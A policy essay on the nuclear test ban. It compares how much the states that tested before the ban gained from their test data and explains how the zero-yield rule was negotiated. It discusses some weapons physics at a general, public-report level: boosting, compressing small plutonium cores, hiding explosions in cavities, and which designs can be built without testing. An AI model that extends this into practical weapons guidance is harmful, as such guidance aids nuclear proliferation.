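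As of 2026, the W87-1 warhead is in development engineering. A cost report from fiscal year 2023 estimated the programme's cost at $15.9 billion. *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* (Liang, 2026) notes signs that NNSA has since revised its estimate.

The W93, a warhead for submarine missiles, has a new designation. The programme for the W93 and its re-entry body, the Mk7, is the first of its kind in the United States in nearly four decades, according to the Navy's statement in Seapower's *Navy W93 Mk7 Program Enters New Phase of Development* (2026). Congress authorised NNSA to start work in fiscal year 2021. The Navy announced on 24 September 2026 that the programme had entered engineering and manufacturing development, the stage for completing a production design and proving that factories can make it. NNSA planned to begin its own development engineering in fiscal year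 2027.

Sources differ on how new the W93 is. According to NNSA (2023), its key nuclear components will all derive from designs that the United States has deployed or tested, and certifying it will not require another nuclear test. At a congressional hearing in February 2020, the admiral in charge of US nuclear forces repeatedly declined to call it a warhead and preferred "new program of record", according to Physics Today's *Take your pick*. The article adds that many experts thought a warhead with new nuclear components would need an underground test. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation sees the number W93 as a sign that the warhead is new, because NNSA had classed every upgrade since the W88 as a variant of an existing warhead. The Center gives a preliminary cost of more than $15 billion and says that the United States intends to deploy the warhead by 2040.

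NNSA's formula is broad enough to cover a warhead that combines a primary from one tested weapon with a secondary from another, even if nobody had ever exploded the two together. Whether that matters depends on how much more energy the primary delivers than the secondary needs, which is classified. The W93 appears to be a new design close to tested ones, but nobody without access to the drawings can say how close. NNSA's promise that the W93 will need no test is still a forecast, since the laboratories have not yet certified it.

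### Britain's Astraea

Britain is developing a warhead called Astraea, or A21/Mk7, alongside the W93. It will be the first British warhead to enter service without live nuclear testing, according to UK Defence Journal's *UK confirms new Astraea nuclear warhead progressing*. The government revealed the name in March 2024 and called the weapon a "sovereign" capability, according to Breaking Defense's *United Kingdom reveals sovereign nuclear warhead name* (2024). Astraea will share the American Mk7 shell and use insensitive high explosives, which are much harder to set off by accident. It should replace the current Holbrook warhead in the 2030s.

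Officials have not said which tested designs the British package draws on. The Federation of American Scientists' *Delays, Deferment, and Continuous At-Sea Deterrence* reports a "very close connection" to the American programme, so Britain may be relying on American nuclear tests as well as its own. Britain had spent £127 million on the replacement warhead, Astraea, by March 2022 but has not released a total cost. A minister has since said that the programme is fully funded within £15 billion for this Parliament, but Army Recognition's *UK's new Astraea nuclear warhead to equip future Dreadnought submarines* reports that this sum also covers maintaining the current warhead. As of 2026, Astraea is still in development.

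Russia and China may well have developed new warheads too, but neither publishes enough about its designs for outsiders to tell how far they differ from tested ones.

### India's forecast of a fourth generation

In August 1996 India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, told the negotiators in Geneva that a ban on explosions alone was not enough. The UN Information Service's *Many Countries, Despite Concerns, Could Accept Draft Test-Ban Treaty, Disarmament Conference Told* (1996) summarizes her as saying that subcritical testing, advanced computer simulation and the weapon-related uses of laser ignition "would lead to fourth generation nuclear weapons". That January she had made a more modest objection, quoted by the Acronym Institute, that developing new warheads or refining existing ones once the treaty was in place would be contrary to its spirit.

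The January complaint proved fairly accurate over the next thirty years. France has fielded a new warhead, and the United States and Britain are developing their own, all with the help of the lawful experiments and simulations that India wanted to restrict. The Department of Energy's 2027 budget request lists the design of nuclear explosive packages, alongside assessment and certification, among the uses of its subcritical testing facilities.

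The August forecast, about "fourth generation" weapons, has fared worse, since nobody is publicly known to have built one. The term has no agreed definition, but people usually count fission bombs as the first generation, hydrogen bombs as the second, and weapons that channel a bomb's energy into a particular form, such as X-rays, as the third. The fourth would be explosives that release nuclear energy without an ordinary fission primary.

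The main obstacle is concentrating enough energy in a small space. The Arms Control Association article gives the example of a ball of plutonium five millimetres across, weighing about a gram. To start a chain reaction in a ball that small, a designer would have to compress it to around 100 times its normal density. That would take about 10 megajoules in 0.06 cubic centimetres, which is 25,000 times the energy in the same volume of high explosive. If a tenth of the plutonium then split, the yield would equal 1.7 tons of high explosive, which a large conventional bomb can approach.

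Lasers can ignite fusion fuel, but only with very large machines. When the United States was planning the National Ignition Facility, scientists hoped to get as much as 100 megajoules of fusion energy from one pellet. The 2025 experiment produced 8.6 megajoules, less than a tenth of that. According to the Arms Control Association article, even a release equal to ten tons of explosive would be useless to an army if producing it took a laser the size of a football field. If a state did shrink the laser into a weapon, the treaty's exemption for laser fusion would not cover the weapon's explosion, because it applies only to releases contained by a vessel.

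Public evidence cannot show how much weapons designers have learned from these experiments. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, worried that laser fusion could yield data useful for new types of weapon, according to the Acronym Institute. Fenstermacher did not think that laser fusion and similar tools posed a serious threat at the time, but expected them to become more important for third-generation weapons. Any gains would appear first in classified computer codes, perhaps decades before outsiders could identify a resulting weapon. India claimed that the research would lead to fourth-generation weapons but gave no date, so the absence of such weapons so far is evidence against the claim but does not disprove it.

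### Holum's list of what the ban would prevent

John Holum, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued the other side in *Statement to the United States Delegation to the Conference on Disarmament* (1996). He wanted to persuade the negotiators that the nuclear-weapon states would have to give something up under the ban. According to the Acronym Institute, he was trying to recover ground Washington had lost by announcing a programme of underground subcritical tests.

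Holum said that without nuclear explosions, those states could not "confidently" pursue the X-ray laser or the "nuclear shotgun", which would use a bomb to hurl pellets at a target. He also named weapons that would turn more of a bomb's energy into microwaves or an electromagnetic pulse, and enhanced-radiation weapons, or neutron bombs, which kill mainly with neutrons. He said the ban would also put "mini-nuke" and "micro-nuke" concepts out of reach.

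Thirty years later, no state is publicly known to have deployed an X-ray laser, a nuclear shotgun or a nuclear-driven microwave weapon. Holum's forecast has held up on these weapons, although the ban may not be the only reason. The United States had largely given up on the X-ray laser by 1992, after technical disappointments and the end of the Cold War, and might not have returned to it even if testing had continued.

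Holum's list was weaker on neutron bombs and low-yield weapons. The United States had tested and built neutron warheads before 1992, so it could in principle return to one of those designs. A low-yield weapon doesn't always need a new concept either. Around 2020, the United States deployed the W76-2, a lower-yield variant of an existing submarine warhead, without a nuclear test. Public estimates put its yield at about five kilotons, far more than the roughly ten tons that some American weapons scientists had in mind for a micro-nuke, so Holum may still be right about the smallest devices.

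Holum overstated the ban's effect when he said that it would "end development of advanced new weapons". He also told the conference that confident development of new designs requires nuclear explosions, but NNSA now says this is not true of the W93. Both positions can be correct only if "new design" means one very different from any tested design, and Holum's claim still stands on that narrower reading.

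Current American plans suggest that the limit still matters. NNSA requested $499 million in 2027 for a programme to design and prototype advanced systems faster, so money is not the obvious obstacle. It also requested about $100 million for future weapons, and Liang finds hints of three new designs in that budget line. One is an air-delivered weapon, probably meant for buried targets, and another is a future submarine warhead. The third, WXX, seems to come from work on re-entry. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Energy Department to Reshuffle Warhead Budgets*, that work covered warheads that do not follow a ballistic path. The Association's *U.S. Congress Committees Seek New Nuclear Systems* reports that in mid-2026 congressional committees proposed authorising new nuclear weapon programmes in advance.

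Public descriptions of these projects concern how a warhead reaches its target and what it can destroy there. None of the projects is described as using a new way of releasing nuclear energy. In *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty*, a review of the treaty's first year for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Arnett had already observed that modernising delivery systems had become more important than modernising warheads. The armed forces may simply have wanted better missiles more than new kinds of warhead, which makes it harder to tell how much the ban has held designers back.

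### How large is the design advantage?

Past testing gives the greatest advantage in reliability. Unlike a newcomer, a state with a varied test archive can change a warhead's explosives, remake its pit or relax its weight limits and still compare the result with a device it has tested.

Even with this advantage, new warheads are expensive and slow to develop. The Department of Energy plans to spend about $4.8 billion on the W87-1 and $6.7 billion on the W93 over fiscal years 2027 to 2031. If the W93 does not enter service until 2040, that will be nearly twenty years after Congress authorised it. The archive removes the need for perhaps half a dozen test explosions, but not for new factories or years of engineering. It gives the experienced states an option that a newcomer could not get, however much it spent, without testing or help from someone who had tested.

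States that no longer test have used their retained know-how to reach buried targets, lower a yield, fit warheads to new missiles and make accidents less likely. These are real military gains, and India had grounds for saying that an equal ban would leave them open to only some countries. Yet as of 2026 the United States has not deployed a newly designed nuclear package since it stopped testing, and Britain's is at least several years away. France has deployed one, but it chose the concept while it could still test. So far, these states have reworked kinds of nuclear explosive they already knew how to build, and there is no public sign that any of them has used this know-how to develop a new kind.

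## How unequal were the nuclear states when testing stopped?

By September 1996, when the CTBT opened for signature, the United States and the Soviet Union had carried out about 85 per cent of the world's nuclear explosions, and France about 10 per cent. Britain and China had each set off 45, India one, and Pakistan and North Korea none.

The counts below come from Fedchenko's *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017*, and the dates from the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*. The last column lists only the best-known laboratories and machines, since most of these states publish little about them.

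| State | Explosions | Last test | Known laboratories and facilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,032 | 23 September 1992 | Los Alamos, Livermore, Sandia; National Ignition Facility; subcritical site in Nevada |
| Soviet Union/Russia | 715 | 24 October 1990 | Design laboratories at Sarov and Snezhinsk; experiments at Novaya Zemlya |
| France | 210 | 27 January 1996 | Laser Mégajoule; EPURE X-ray facility; EXA1 supercomputers |
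| United Kingdom | 45 | 26 November 1991 | Atomic Weapons Establishment; Orion laser; shared use of EPURE |
| China | 45 | 29 July 1996 | Academy of Engineering Physics; Shenguang lasers; Lop Nor site |
| North Korea | 6 | 3 September 2017 | Nuclear Weapons Institute |
| India | 3 | 13 May 1998 | Bhabha Atomic Research Centre |
| Pakistan | 2 | 30 May 1998 | Few public details |
| Israel | None confirmed | – | Few public details |

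From 1962 Britain tested only in Nevada, jointly with the United States. Fedchenko counts those 24 joint tests as British only, but the US Department of Energy now counts them as American too. The department's US total is the more familiar 1,054, or 1,030 without the joint tests. Fedchenko's US total is 1,032 because it leaves out the joint tests but includes the two bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

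Most experts believe Israel has nuclear weapons, though Israel has never confirmed this. A suspected explosion over the South Atlantic in 1979 may have been an Israeli test. The Arms Control Association considers the independent evidence for this strong, but leaves the event out of its tally of nuclear tests because no government or international body has officially attributed it.

### Why the number of tests is a poor measure

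The number of tests depends on what counts as one. Under the usual definition, which the superpowers agreed for the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, explosions within a tenth of a second and a two-kilometre circle count as one test. Pakistan says it detonated five devices on 28 May 1998, and the table counts them as one test. The 715 Soviet tests involved 969 explosions, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002). That figure leaves out about 90 hydronuclear experiments. The totals also include some tests that exposed military equipment to a nuclear blast and taught designers little about the warhead itself.

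Later tests usually add less than early ones. As a rough illustration, if every test gave an independent measurement of the same quantity, the random error in the average would shrink with the square root of the number of tests. The United States conducted 23 times as many tests as China, but its error would be about a fifth of China's. Ten more tests would halve the error of a state that had done three, but would reduce the American error by only half of one per cent.

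Variety also matters, because different tests can measure different things. Ten well-chosen explosions might expose a mistake in a computer code that a hundred similar ones had missed. Instruments matter as well, because repeating a measurement with a faulty gauge repeats the error. A crew in 1995 could record far more of an explosion than a crew in 1950, and it could choose what to measure with a particular computer model in mind.

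The National Academy of Sciences also judged that other countries could make more relative progress with additional tests than the United States could, and that India or Pakistan would gain much more from a given number of tests than Russia or China would. The ban therefore stopped the least experienced states when they had the most to learn from each further test. This supports India's complaint better than the raw totals do.

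Computing power, by contrast, was no longer much of a barrier. Designers had developed much of the enduring US stockpile on mainframes that performed ten million operations per second. By 2000 a personal computer was a hundred times faster, and basic programs for simulating fluids and neutrons were publicly available. A newcomer could buy as much computing power as a 1970s weapons laboratory had, but would still lack the test results that had made the laboratory's codes trustworthy.

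### What a small test teaches, and to whom

Two American expert committees have come closest to measuring what past testing is worth. To judge whether other countries could gain much by cheating on the ban, they listed what a state might learn from tests of different sizes. The National Academy of Sciences published the original comparison, and the National Research Council (2012) updated it. Both committees separated countries with more test experience or design skill from countries with less. They put a country in the less experienced group if it lacked an adequate combination of test data, advanced instruments and analytical methods, and had not received the relevant knowledge from anyone else.

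A boosted weapon has a little fusion fuel inside its fission core. The fusion releases extra neutrons that split more of the plutonium or uranium, so the weapon can be smaller and lighter for the same yield. A one-point safety test checks that a warhead would release almost no nuclear energy if its explosives went off by accident at a single point. The table condenses the 2012 version.

| Size of test | Less experienced state | What a more experienced state could add |
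|---|---|---|
| Subcritical, allowed by the treaty | Study materials; develop a simple, bulky fission weapon | Limited insights into boosted designs |
| Below 1 ton | Gain experience with weapons physics | Check one-point safety; validate some unboosted designs; resolve some stockpile and code problems |
| 1 to 100 tons | Check one-point safety; work on unboosted designs | Develop low-yield weapons |
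| 100 tons to 1 kiloton | Work on better implosion designs | Prove compact weapons of up to 1 kiloton; validate some codes |
| 1 to 10 kilotons | Begin work on low-yield boosted weapons; eventually test some low-yield hydrogen bombs | Develop and fully test the same kinds of weapon |
| Above 10 kilotons | Eventually develop boosted weapons and hydrogen bombs | Test new configurations and advanced concepts |

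Testing experience matters most for small explosions. A veteran laboratory can compare a tiny release of energy with its records of full-scale tests and use the result to correct its computer code. A newcomer without such records cannot tell what the same result implies for a full-sized weapon. The difference narrows above a kiloton, where both could eventually develop many of the same weapons, though the newcomer would probably need more attempts.

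A treaty that allowed very small tests would therefore probably have been more unequal than the zero-yield ban, because experienced states could have used hydronuclear experiments and newcomers hardly could. It is less clear how much the experienced states would have gained. The National Research Council found that such tests would have limited value for the US stockpile, because stewardship already offered better tools. US laboratories had conducted 46 of them during the testing moratorium of 1958–61 to resolve safety problems. Soviet physicists used the technique much more, including to study how plutonium and uranium behave under extreme pressure. Even the two most experienced states had thus accumulated different know-how, and the Council thought Russia might still benefit from tests that the United States had little reason to want.

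For the simplest weapons, past testing gives almost no advantage. The United States used the Hiroshima bomb, which fired one piece of uranium into another, without a prior nuclear test of the design. South Africa later built six lighter weapons of the same type, also without a nuclear test. According to the National Academy of Sciences, a competent state that could get the plutonium could also copy the Nagasaki bomb with some confidence.

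An untested state's main disadvantage is the weight of its weapons. The Nagasaki bomb weighed 9,000 pounds (about 4,100 kilograms), while a Scud, a common short-range missile, carries 1,000 kilograms. The Academy thought that an untested state might build a weapon of 1,000 to 2,000 pounds (about 450 to 900 kilograms), though with less confidence. That could fit on a Scud, but the state could not achieve the much larger weight savings of boosted weapons and hydrogen bombs without tests well above a kiloton.

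A test ban limits the experienced states too. The Council's 2012 committee concluded that Russia and China would probably need several multi-kiloton tests to deploy new strategic weapons outside the range of designs they had tested, though Russia's range is wide. In 2002, the Academy had doubted that Russia could confidently develop new weapons, even small ones, under a zero-yield ban. By 2012, the Council thought Russia could "almost certainly" field new low-yield tactical weapons based on past designs. The two judgments use "new" differently, but the later committee was plainly more confident about what could be developed from an old archive.

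Past testing also helps a state cheat. One way to hide an explosion is to set it off in a large underground cavity, which muffles the shock. In the American Sterling test of 1966, a 380-ton explosion in a salt cavity left by an earlier nuclear test produced seismic waves like those of a 5.4-ton explosion in solid ground. The Soviet Union's comparable experiment, in 1976, also used a cavity left by a bigger explosion. A newcomer would have to mine its own cavity, predict a low yield accurately and keep radioactive gas from leaking, all without practice. The experienced states could hide tests more easily and would learn more from them, though both committees thought the results would add little to the threat those states already posed.

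These comparisons are the judgments of experts who were advising the US government on what the ban meant for American security. The 2012 committee concluded that secret tests by other countries were unlikely to require the United States to resume its own, but it left open whether a return to full-scale testing by others would. An Indian reader could accept every entry and still object that the countries in the right-hand column had built up large archives of test data before trying to close off testing to others.

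### France and China test until the last moment

After 204 explosions, France still believed it lacked the right data. President François Mitterrand had suspended testing in 1992, and a panel of military experts advised his successor, Jacques Chirac, to resume. The panel argued that scientists did not yet know enough to modernise the arsenal through simulation, and that the laboratory substitutes had to be ready by 2002 (Los Angeles Times, 1995). According to a statement of the French case in The Independent, the 1992 halt had come "a little too early" for France to collect the data it needed.

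In June 1995 Chirac announced eight final tests in the South Pacific. France's atomic energy commission, the CEA (2026), still describes the campaign as indispensable to moving permanently to simulation. After the first explosion, on 5 September, the defence ministry said in a communiqué, held in the Nuclear Weapon Archive, that the yield was below 20 kilotons and that the test was meant to develop simulation.

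Suzanna van Moyland of Vertic, a British arms-control group, suspected another motive. She told The Independent that eight tests were too many and too expensive for the explanation to make sense. She thought the military might also be testing two new warheads, one for submarines and one for an air-launched missile. The newspaper reported that Britain and the United States were moving to laboratory methods that used old test data and better computers.

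Both explanations turned out to be largely right. In an answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, the French government later said that future weapons would be based on devices tested in the last campaign, and that its scientists could not use simulation to design new types of weapon because those would require another series of tests. France used the "robust" concept from the last campaign in the warheads for both its air-launched and submarine-launched missiles.

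Chirac stopped after six tests. Two days after the last and largest, he said on television that France would have "a viable and modern defense", according to the Los Angeles Times' *France Ends Nuclear Tests, to Press for Ban*. He may have stopped because the scientists had all they needed, or because worldwide protests had made two more tests too politically damaging. The Moscow Times' *Nuclear Test Costs Dwarfed Benefits* reported that strategic analysts thought the political damage had almost certainly outweighed the military gain.

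The successor programme, called Simulation, began in 1996. It consists of detailed models of the physics, computer codes that combine them, and experiments that check the results, according to a parliamentary hearing published by the Assemblée nationale. The machines took longer than the experts of 1995 had wanted. An X-ray facility called Airix opened at the end of 1999, but its successor, EPURE, and the Laser Mégajoule began work only in 2014, according to the CEA (2018). The laser is 300 metres long and directs 176 beams at a target a few millimetres across. By 2024 the EXA1 supercomputers, which perform more than a hundred million billion operations per second, had replaced the previous generation, according to the CEA (2026). France gave priority to collecting data from nuclear tests before testing stopped because it could keep buying better machines afterwards but could not collect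 more of that data.

China tested even later. It carried out seven explosions between the start of 1993 and July 1996, nearly a sixth of its total, after the United States, Russia and Britain had stopped. The last was on 29 July, eight weeks before China signed the treaty, and China announced a moratorium starting on 30 July.

China did not explain what each test was for, so outsiders have had to infer it. A National Academy of Sciences committee thought China had probably tested a warhead for its new mobile missiles before it signed the treaty. Further tests might have produced lighter designs, but the committee noted that a warhead's size depends at least as much on non-nuclear parts, such as power supplies and fuses, which China could still improve. It also thought China could greatly expand its forces using warhead types it had already tested. China's 45 explosions gave it little test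 data by American standards, but probably enough for the weapons it wanted next.

### Borrowed tests and exported computers

Britain had exploded no more devices than China, but it could draw on much more experience. It has exchanged weapons information with the United States under a 1958 agreement, and its Atomic Weapons Establishment works closely with the American laboratories. Britain has no test site of its own, so after the ban it returned to Nevada for joint subcritical experiments in 2002 and 2006. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars the United States from giving Britain a finished warhead, but the two countries' designers have still compared results. In 2010 Britain also agreed with France to share an X-ray facility at Valduc in Burgundy, now part of EPURE.

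France had received help less openly. In 1989 the American political scientist Richard Ullman revealed that, from the 1970s, US officials had given French designers "negative guidance". The French described what they were trying, and the Americans indicated whether it was the wrong approach. In June 1996, as the test-ban talks neared their end, the two governments reportedly agreed to share some of the data and computer methods they would use to maintain warheads without testing.

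The National Academy of Sciences describes help that one state could give another, ranging from tips about dead ends to computer codes, working drawings and complete devices. Advice from an experienced tester could reduce the number of tests that the recipient needed. It would still need some, because substituting one material or making one part slightly differently might produce a weapon that failed. A full-scale explosion would show that the blueprint was genuine and that the recipient had copied it correctly.

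The United States also reportedly considered helping its rivals. On a visit to Beijing in October 1994, Defence Secretary William Perry is said to have offered China simulation technology if it stopped testing. Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's atomic energy minister, claimed that Washington had promised his laboratories powerful computers in return for Russian support for the treaty. Such offers made sense for a government that wanted the ban, because a state that trusted its existing warheads would have less reason to test, and Russia and China already had enough weapons to deter an attack.

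In 1996 and 1997, the weapons laboratories of Mikhailov's ministry acquired Silicon Graphics and IBM computers without waiting for an American licence. An IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty to illegal exports and paid $8.5 million. The computers were valuable to Russia because it could use them to study the results of 715 tests. With the same computers, India would have had results from only one explosion to study until May 1998.

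### India's tests of May 1998

India detonated three devices together on 11 May 1998 and two more on 13 May, at Pokhran in Rajasthan. Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee explained the decision in a letter to President Clinton, citing a nuclear-armed China, which had invaded India in 1962, and Pakistan, which he said China had helped to become a covert nuclear power. India had refused to join the CTBT two years earlier, so the treaty did not bind it, but India faced growing pressure to sign.

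The Indian government also gave a technical reason for the 13 May explosions, saying they would generate additional data for computer simulation and help India conduct subcritical experiments later if it needed them. France had made a similar argument in 1995. India then declared a moratorium on further tests.

On 17 May India's scientists announced yields of about 43 kilotons for a thermonuclear device, 12 for a fission bomb, and well under one for each of three smaller devices. Officials later raised the two larger figures to 45 and 15. The scientists claimed that the tests had validated designs for several kinds of weapon and significantly improved their ability to simulate new ones.

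Foreign seismologists soon doubted India's announced yields, and many put the combined yield of the 11 May explosions between 10 and 20 kilotons, about a third of the announced total or less. In 2002 a National Academy of Sciences committee noted "substantial doubt" that India had tested a true thermonuclear weapon. The committee thought that if India had not, it could make essentially no progress towards stockpiling one without breaking a test ban.

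The dispute matters for the claim about simulation because, if the device's secondary worked as designed, India had a real thermonuclear result to check its codes against. If the secondary barely reacted, designers could learn from the failure but could not use it to confirm that their calculation of a successful explosion was right.

In August 2009 K. Santhanam, who had directed the preparation of the test site for India's defence research organisation, sided with the sceptics. He said the thermonuclear device had fallen far short of its intended yield and that India should therefore not sign the CTBT. He cited his organisation's instruments and the state of the ground, where the smaller fission bomb had left a large crater but the shaft that had held the supposedly much bigger device was largely intact.

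The government rejected this. M. K. Narayanan, the national security adviser, dismissed Santhanam as a maverick. Anil Kakodkar, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, and Rajagopala Chidambaram, who had led it in 1998, said that several methods had confirmed the original figures, including chemical analysis of radioactive samples drilled from the site. They attributed the difference between the craters to depth and rock type. They also said that the designers had limited the thermonuclear yield to protect a nearby village, and that India could now build weapons of up to about 200 kilotons without another test.

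Radiochemical analysis could settle the matter, because fusion and fission leave different traces, but India has not released enough data for outsiders to check. Seismic estimates do not settle it because they depend on assumptions about the local rock. Each side also had a reason to favor its own answer. Santhanam wanted to keep the option of testing open, and the officials were defending their own work.

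Even if the official yields are right, India has tested only one thermonuclear device. It might trust its codes for similar designs, but a 200-kiloton weapon would have more than four times the yield. The risk of that step depends on how the design changes, so nobody can calculate it from the yield alone. After 204 explosions, France had still considered its data insufficient for modernising by simulation. India's confidence may reflect more modest requirements than France's, or its government's reluctance to admit that it needed another test.

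### Pakistan and North Korea

Pakistan responded to India's tests by announcing five detonations on 28 May and a sixth on 30 May, all using enriched uranium. Seismologists again estimated lower yields than the government claimed. The National Academy of Sciences thought Pakistan could stockpile the fission weapons it had tested, and perhaps build a simple plutonium bomb, but would need more nuclear tests to develop boosted weapons. Pakistan may have learned from more than its own tests, since China reportedly gave it a proven bomb design in the early 1980s.

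North Korea continued testing long after the others had stopped. Its first explosion, in October 2006, probably released less than a kiloton. Most estimates for its sixth, in September 2017, range from about 100 to 200 kilotons. The country's Nuclear Weapons Institute called the device a hydrogen bomb and said it had measured the total yield, the balance between fission and fusion, and the share of nuclear material that had reacted. Fedchenko reports that most commentators found the claim plausible, but notes that seismic waves reveal the size of an explosion, not the type of device. If the claim is true, North Korea developed a hydrogen bomb in six tests over eleven years, which suggests that a state with almost no test archive could still gain a lot from a few explosions.

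## Why did the treaty leave simulation legal, and who objected?

Talks on the CTBT opened in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum in Geneva whose 38 members, including India and Pakistan, took decisions by consensus. Formally, all 38 would decide what the treaty prohibited, but in practice the five nuclear-weapon states negotiated this in private meetings on "activities not prohibited" while most other delegations waited for the result. According to Johnson's *Unfinished Business* (2009), all five governments wanted to protect their weapons work but could not agree on which parts of it to exempt. Johnson, a former Greenpeace campaigner for a test ban, followed the talks from Geneva and co-founded the Acronym Institute, so her book and the institute's reports give much the same well-informed but partisan view.

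### Five ideas of a negligible explosion

At first, each of the five nuclear-weapon states wanted some nuclear explosions to stay legal. The table shows the limits Johnson reports for 1994, in TNT equivalent, beside Fedchenko's count of the explosions each state had carried out by September 1996.

| State | Largest explosion it wanted to allow | Explosions carried out |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8 kilograms (4 pounds) | 1,032 |
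| United Kingdom | About 45 kilograms | 45 |
| Russia | 10 tons | 715 |
| France | 100 to 300 tons | 210 |
| China | Perhaps 500 tons | 45 |

The American figure came from a safety rule. US officials called a warhead "one-point safe" if a sharp blow, such as from a bullet or a fall, had less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear yield above 1.8 kilograms. They treated anything smaller as zero. China refused to negotiate over numbers, and others only thought it would want 500 tons if the rest agreed on a limit. China officially proposed banning every weapon test explosion that released nuclear energy while exempting explosions for civil purposes.

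The highest figure is nearly 280,000 times the lowest, and much of that gap probably reflects retained know-how. The United States had the most data and the best substitutes for testing, so it could manage with tiny explosions. France had not yet refined its simulations and wanted explosions big enough to make up for that. (Britain had few tests of its own but could draw on American experience.)

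A limit that suited France would also have let every other country do serious weapons work. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, concluded that tests with yields of 100 to 200 tons would let designers study fusion and partly check a new boosted weapon.

Britain and France also wanted the right to conduct an occasional full test in "exceptional circumstances", perhaps every five or ten years, to confirm that their weapons were safe. The other three opposed this because nobody could verify that a state was not using a safety test to improve a design. Britain and France dropped the idea in April 1995. The United States had proposed letting states withdraw easily from the treaty after ten years, but abandoned the proposal in January 1995 after its allies objected.

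### How the limit fell to zero

In May 1995 the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely. As part of the deal, the nuclear-weapon states accepted 1996 as the deadline for a test ban and agreed to show "utmost restraint" on testing in the meantime. China tested a nuclear device four days later. In June France announced its final series of tests, and William Perry, the US defence secretary, confirmed that Washington was considering whether the ban should allow explosions of up to several hundred tons. The Pentagon wanted the limit set at 500 tons.

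Many non-nuclear states felt cheated. They had just given up their best leverage, the threat not to extend the older treaty. Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch ambassador, called a meeting on 27 June to bring the question of scope back to the full conference, and opposition to any threshold hardened there.

In 1994 officials had argued for permitting very small nuclear explosions because they were difficult to identify. From early 1995 campaigners cited the same difficulty as a reason to ban them, since legal hydronuclear experiments would give a cheating state a ready explanation for suspicious activity at its test site.

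The US energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, asked JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, whether small tests were worth having. In a report made public on 4 August 1995, during a Senate debate on the subject, JASON concluded that explosions below a kiloton would be of only marginal use in keeping the stockpile safe. This badly weakened the technical case for the Pentagon's 500 tons, and the weapons establishment could not easily dismiss JASON's scientists. Some scientists at the weapons laboratories wanted to go on testing, while others stood to gain from the money for stewardship.

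France's announcement had meanwhile set off protests and boycotts of French wine across several continents. Chirac reportedly complained that nobody had warned him it was fifty years since the bombing of Hiroshima. In July, French commandos boarded a Greenpeace ship near the Pacific test site while international media filmed. In the United States, 137 members of Congress, including 24 senators, signed letters urging Clinton to support a complete ban, and grass-roots groups collected more than 35,000 messages.

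On 9 August a French spokesman said on American radio that France would accept a ban with no threshold. The French ambassador confirmed it in Geneva the next day, and Clinton announced the US commitment to zero yield the day after that.

Johnson gives much of the credit to campaigners, while French diplomats have claimed it for France. The protests help explain the timing, because both presidents needed to win back goodwill that August. But the five had been deadlocked for over a year, and each possible threshold suited one of them at the expense of others, whereas zero favoured none of them. France also had its own reason to accept zero. According to the Acronym Institute, Paris said its final tests had made it possible to drop the demand for a threshold.

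Britain, which had no test site of its own, followed in September. China agreed in March 1996 and pointed out that it had opposed thresholds all along. Russia was furious and held out until May 1996, agreeing after Clinton reassured Boris Yeltsin at two summits about technical assistance.

### Clinton's six safeguards

Clinton's announcement came with six conditions, which he called safeguards. They did not form part of the treaty, but they were the terms on which the United States would join it:

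- a well-funded, long-term stockpile stewardship programme;
- modern nuclear laboratories, with research that would attract and keep good scientists;
- a basic ability to resume nuclear testing;
- continued research on monitoring the ban;
- continued intelligence work on other countries' nuclear programmes;
- readiness to withdraw from the treaty and test if the secretaries of defence and energy could no longer certify a type of weapon that the United States considered critical to its deterrent.

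The first three safeguards protect what the country had learned from testing. The first, stewardship, funds the codes and experiments, the second retains the staff, and the third keeps the Nevada test site usable. The laboratories and the Pentagon had extracted similar promises from President Kennedy before the partial ban of 1963. The promises were larger this time because the ban was complete. The Acronym Institute calls the subcritical experiments in the stewardship package a "pay-off" to the Pentagon and the laboratories for accepting zero yield.

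Some weapons experts thought a much smaller programme than Clinton's would do. Sergei Kortunov, a Russian foreign ministry official, said inspections and non-nuclear tests would be enough, and Garwin's case for remanufacture rested on similar methods. But Clinton also had to get a treaty past the Senate, and the laboratories would have opposed him if he had offered them only inspection and factory work. Even Johnson, who had good reason to want a stricter bargain, thinks Clinton had to compromise when he did to save the negotiations.

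The other nuclear powers attached much the same terms. Britain said it would need to keep its design resources. In May 1996, Russia listed five measures that closely resembled Clinton's and added its own version of the right to withdraw. India was therefore objecting to something the negotiators had knowingly allowed, since several of the states with the most know-how had said openly that they would join only if they could maintain it.

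The Department of Energy made this plain in November 1995, when it announced that it would begin subcritical tests with plutonium in June 1996, just when negotiators hoped to finish the treaty. The announcement was so clumsy that some people in Washington suspected the treaty's opponents of sabotage. Egypt, Pakistan and Sri Lanka criticised it in Geneva, Western governments quietly asked for a delay, and the administration postponed the tests until after the treaty had opened for signature.

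### Three drafts of one sentence

The dispute over simulation concerned a few words in Article I. In March 1995 Australia proposed banning "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". This became the treaty's rule, but the words did not by themselves settle whether very small yields were allowed. In 1994 the United States had supported almost the same wording while treating yields of up to 1.8 kilograms of TNT equivalent as zero. The wording had not changed by August 1995, when the United States read it as banning hydronuclear experiments too.

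In June 1995, Indonesia proposed banning "any nuclear weapon test or any nuclear explosion". Omitting the word "explosion" after "test" would have extended the ban to tests in which nothing exploded. Indonesia had said that it wanted to include supercomputer simulation. But its text did not define "test", and a strict reader might have applied it to flight tests of unarmed warheads or even to shaking a component on a bench.

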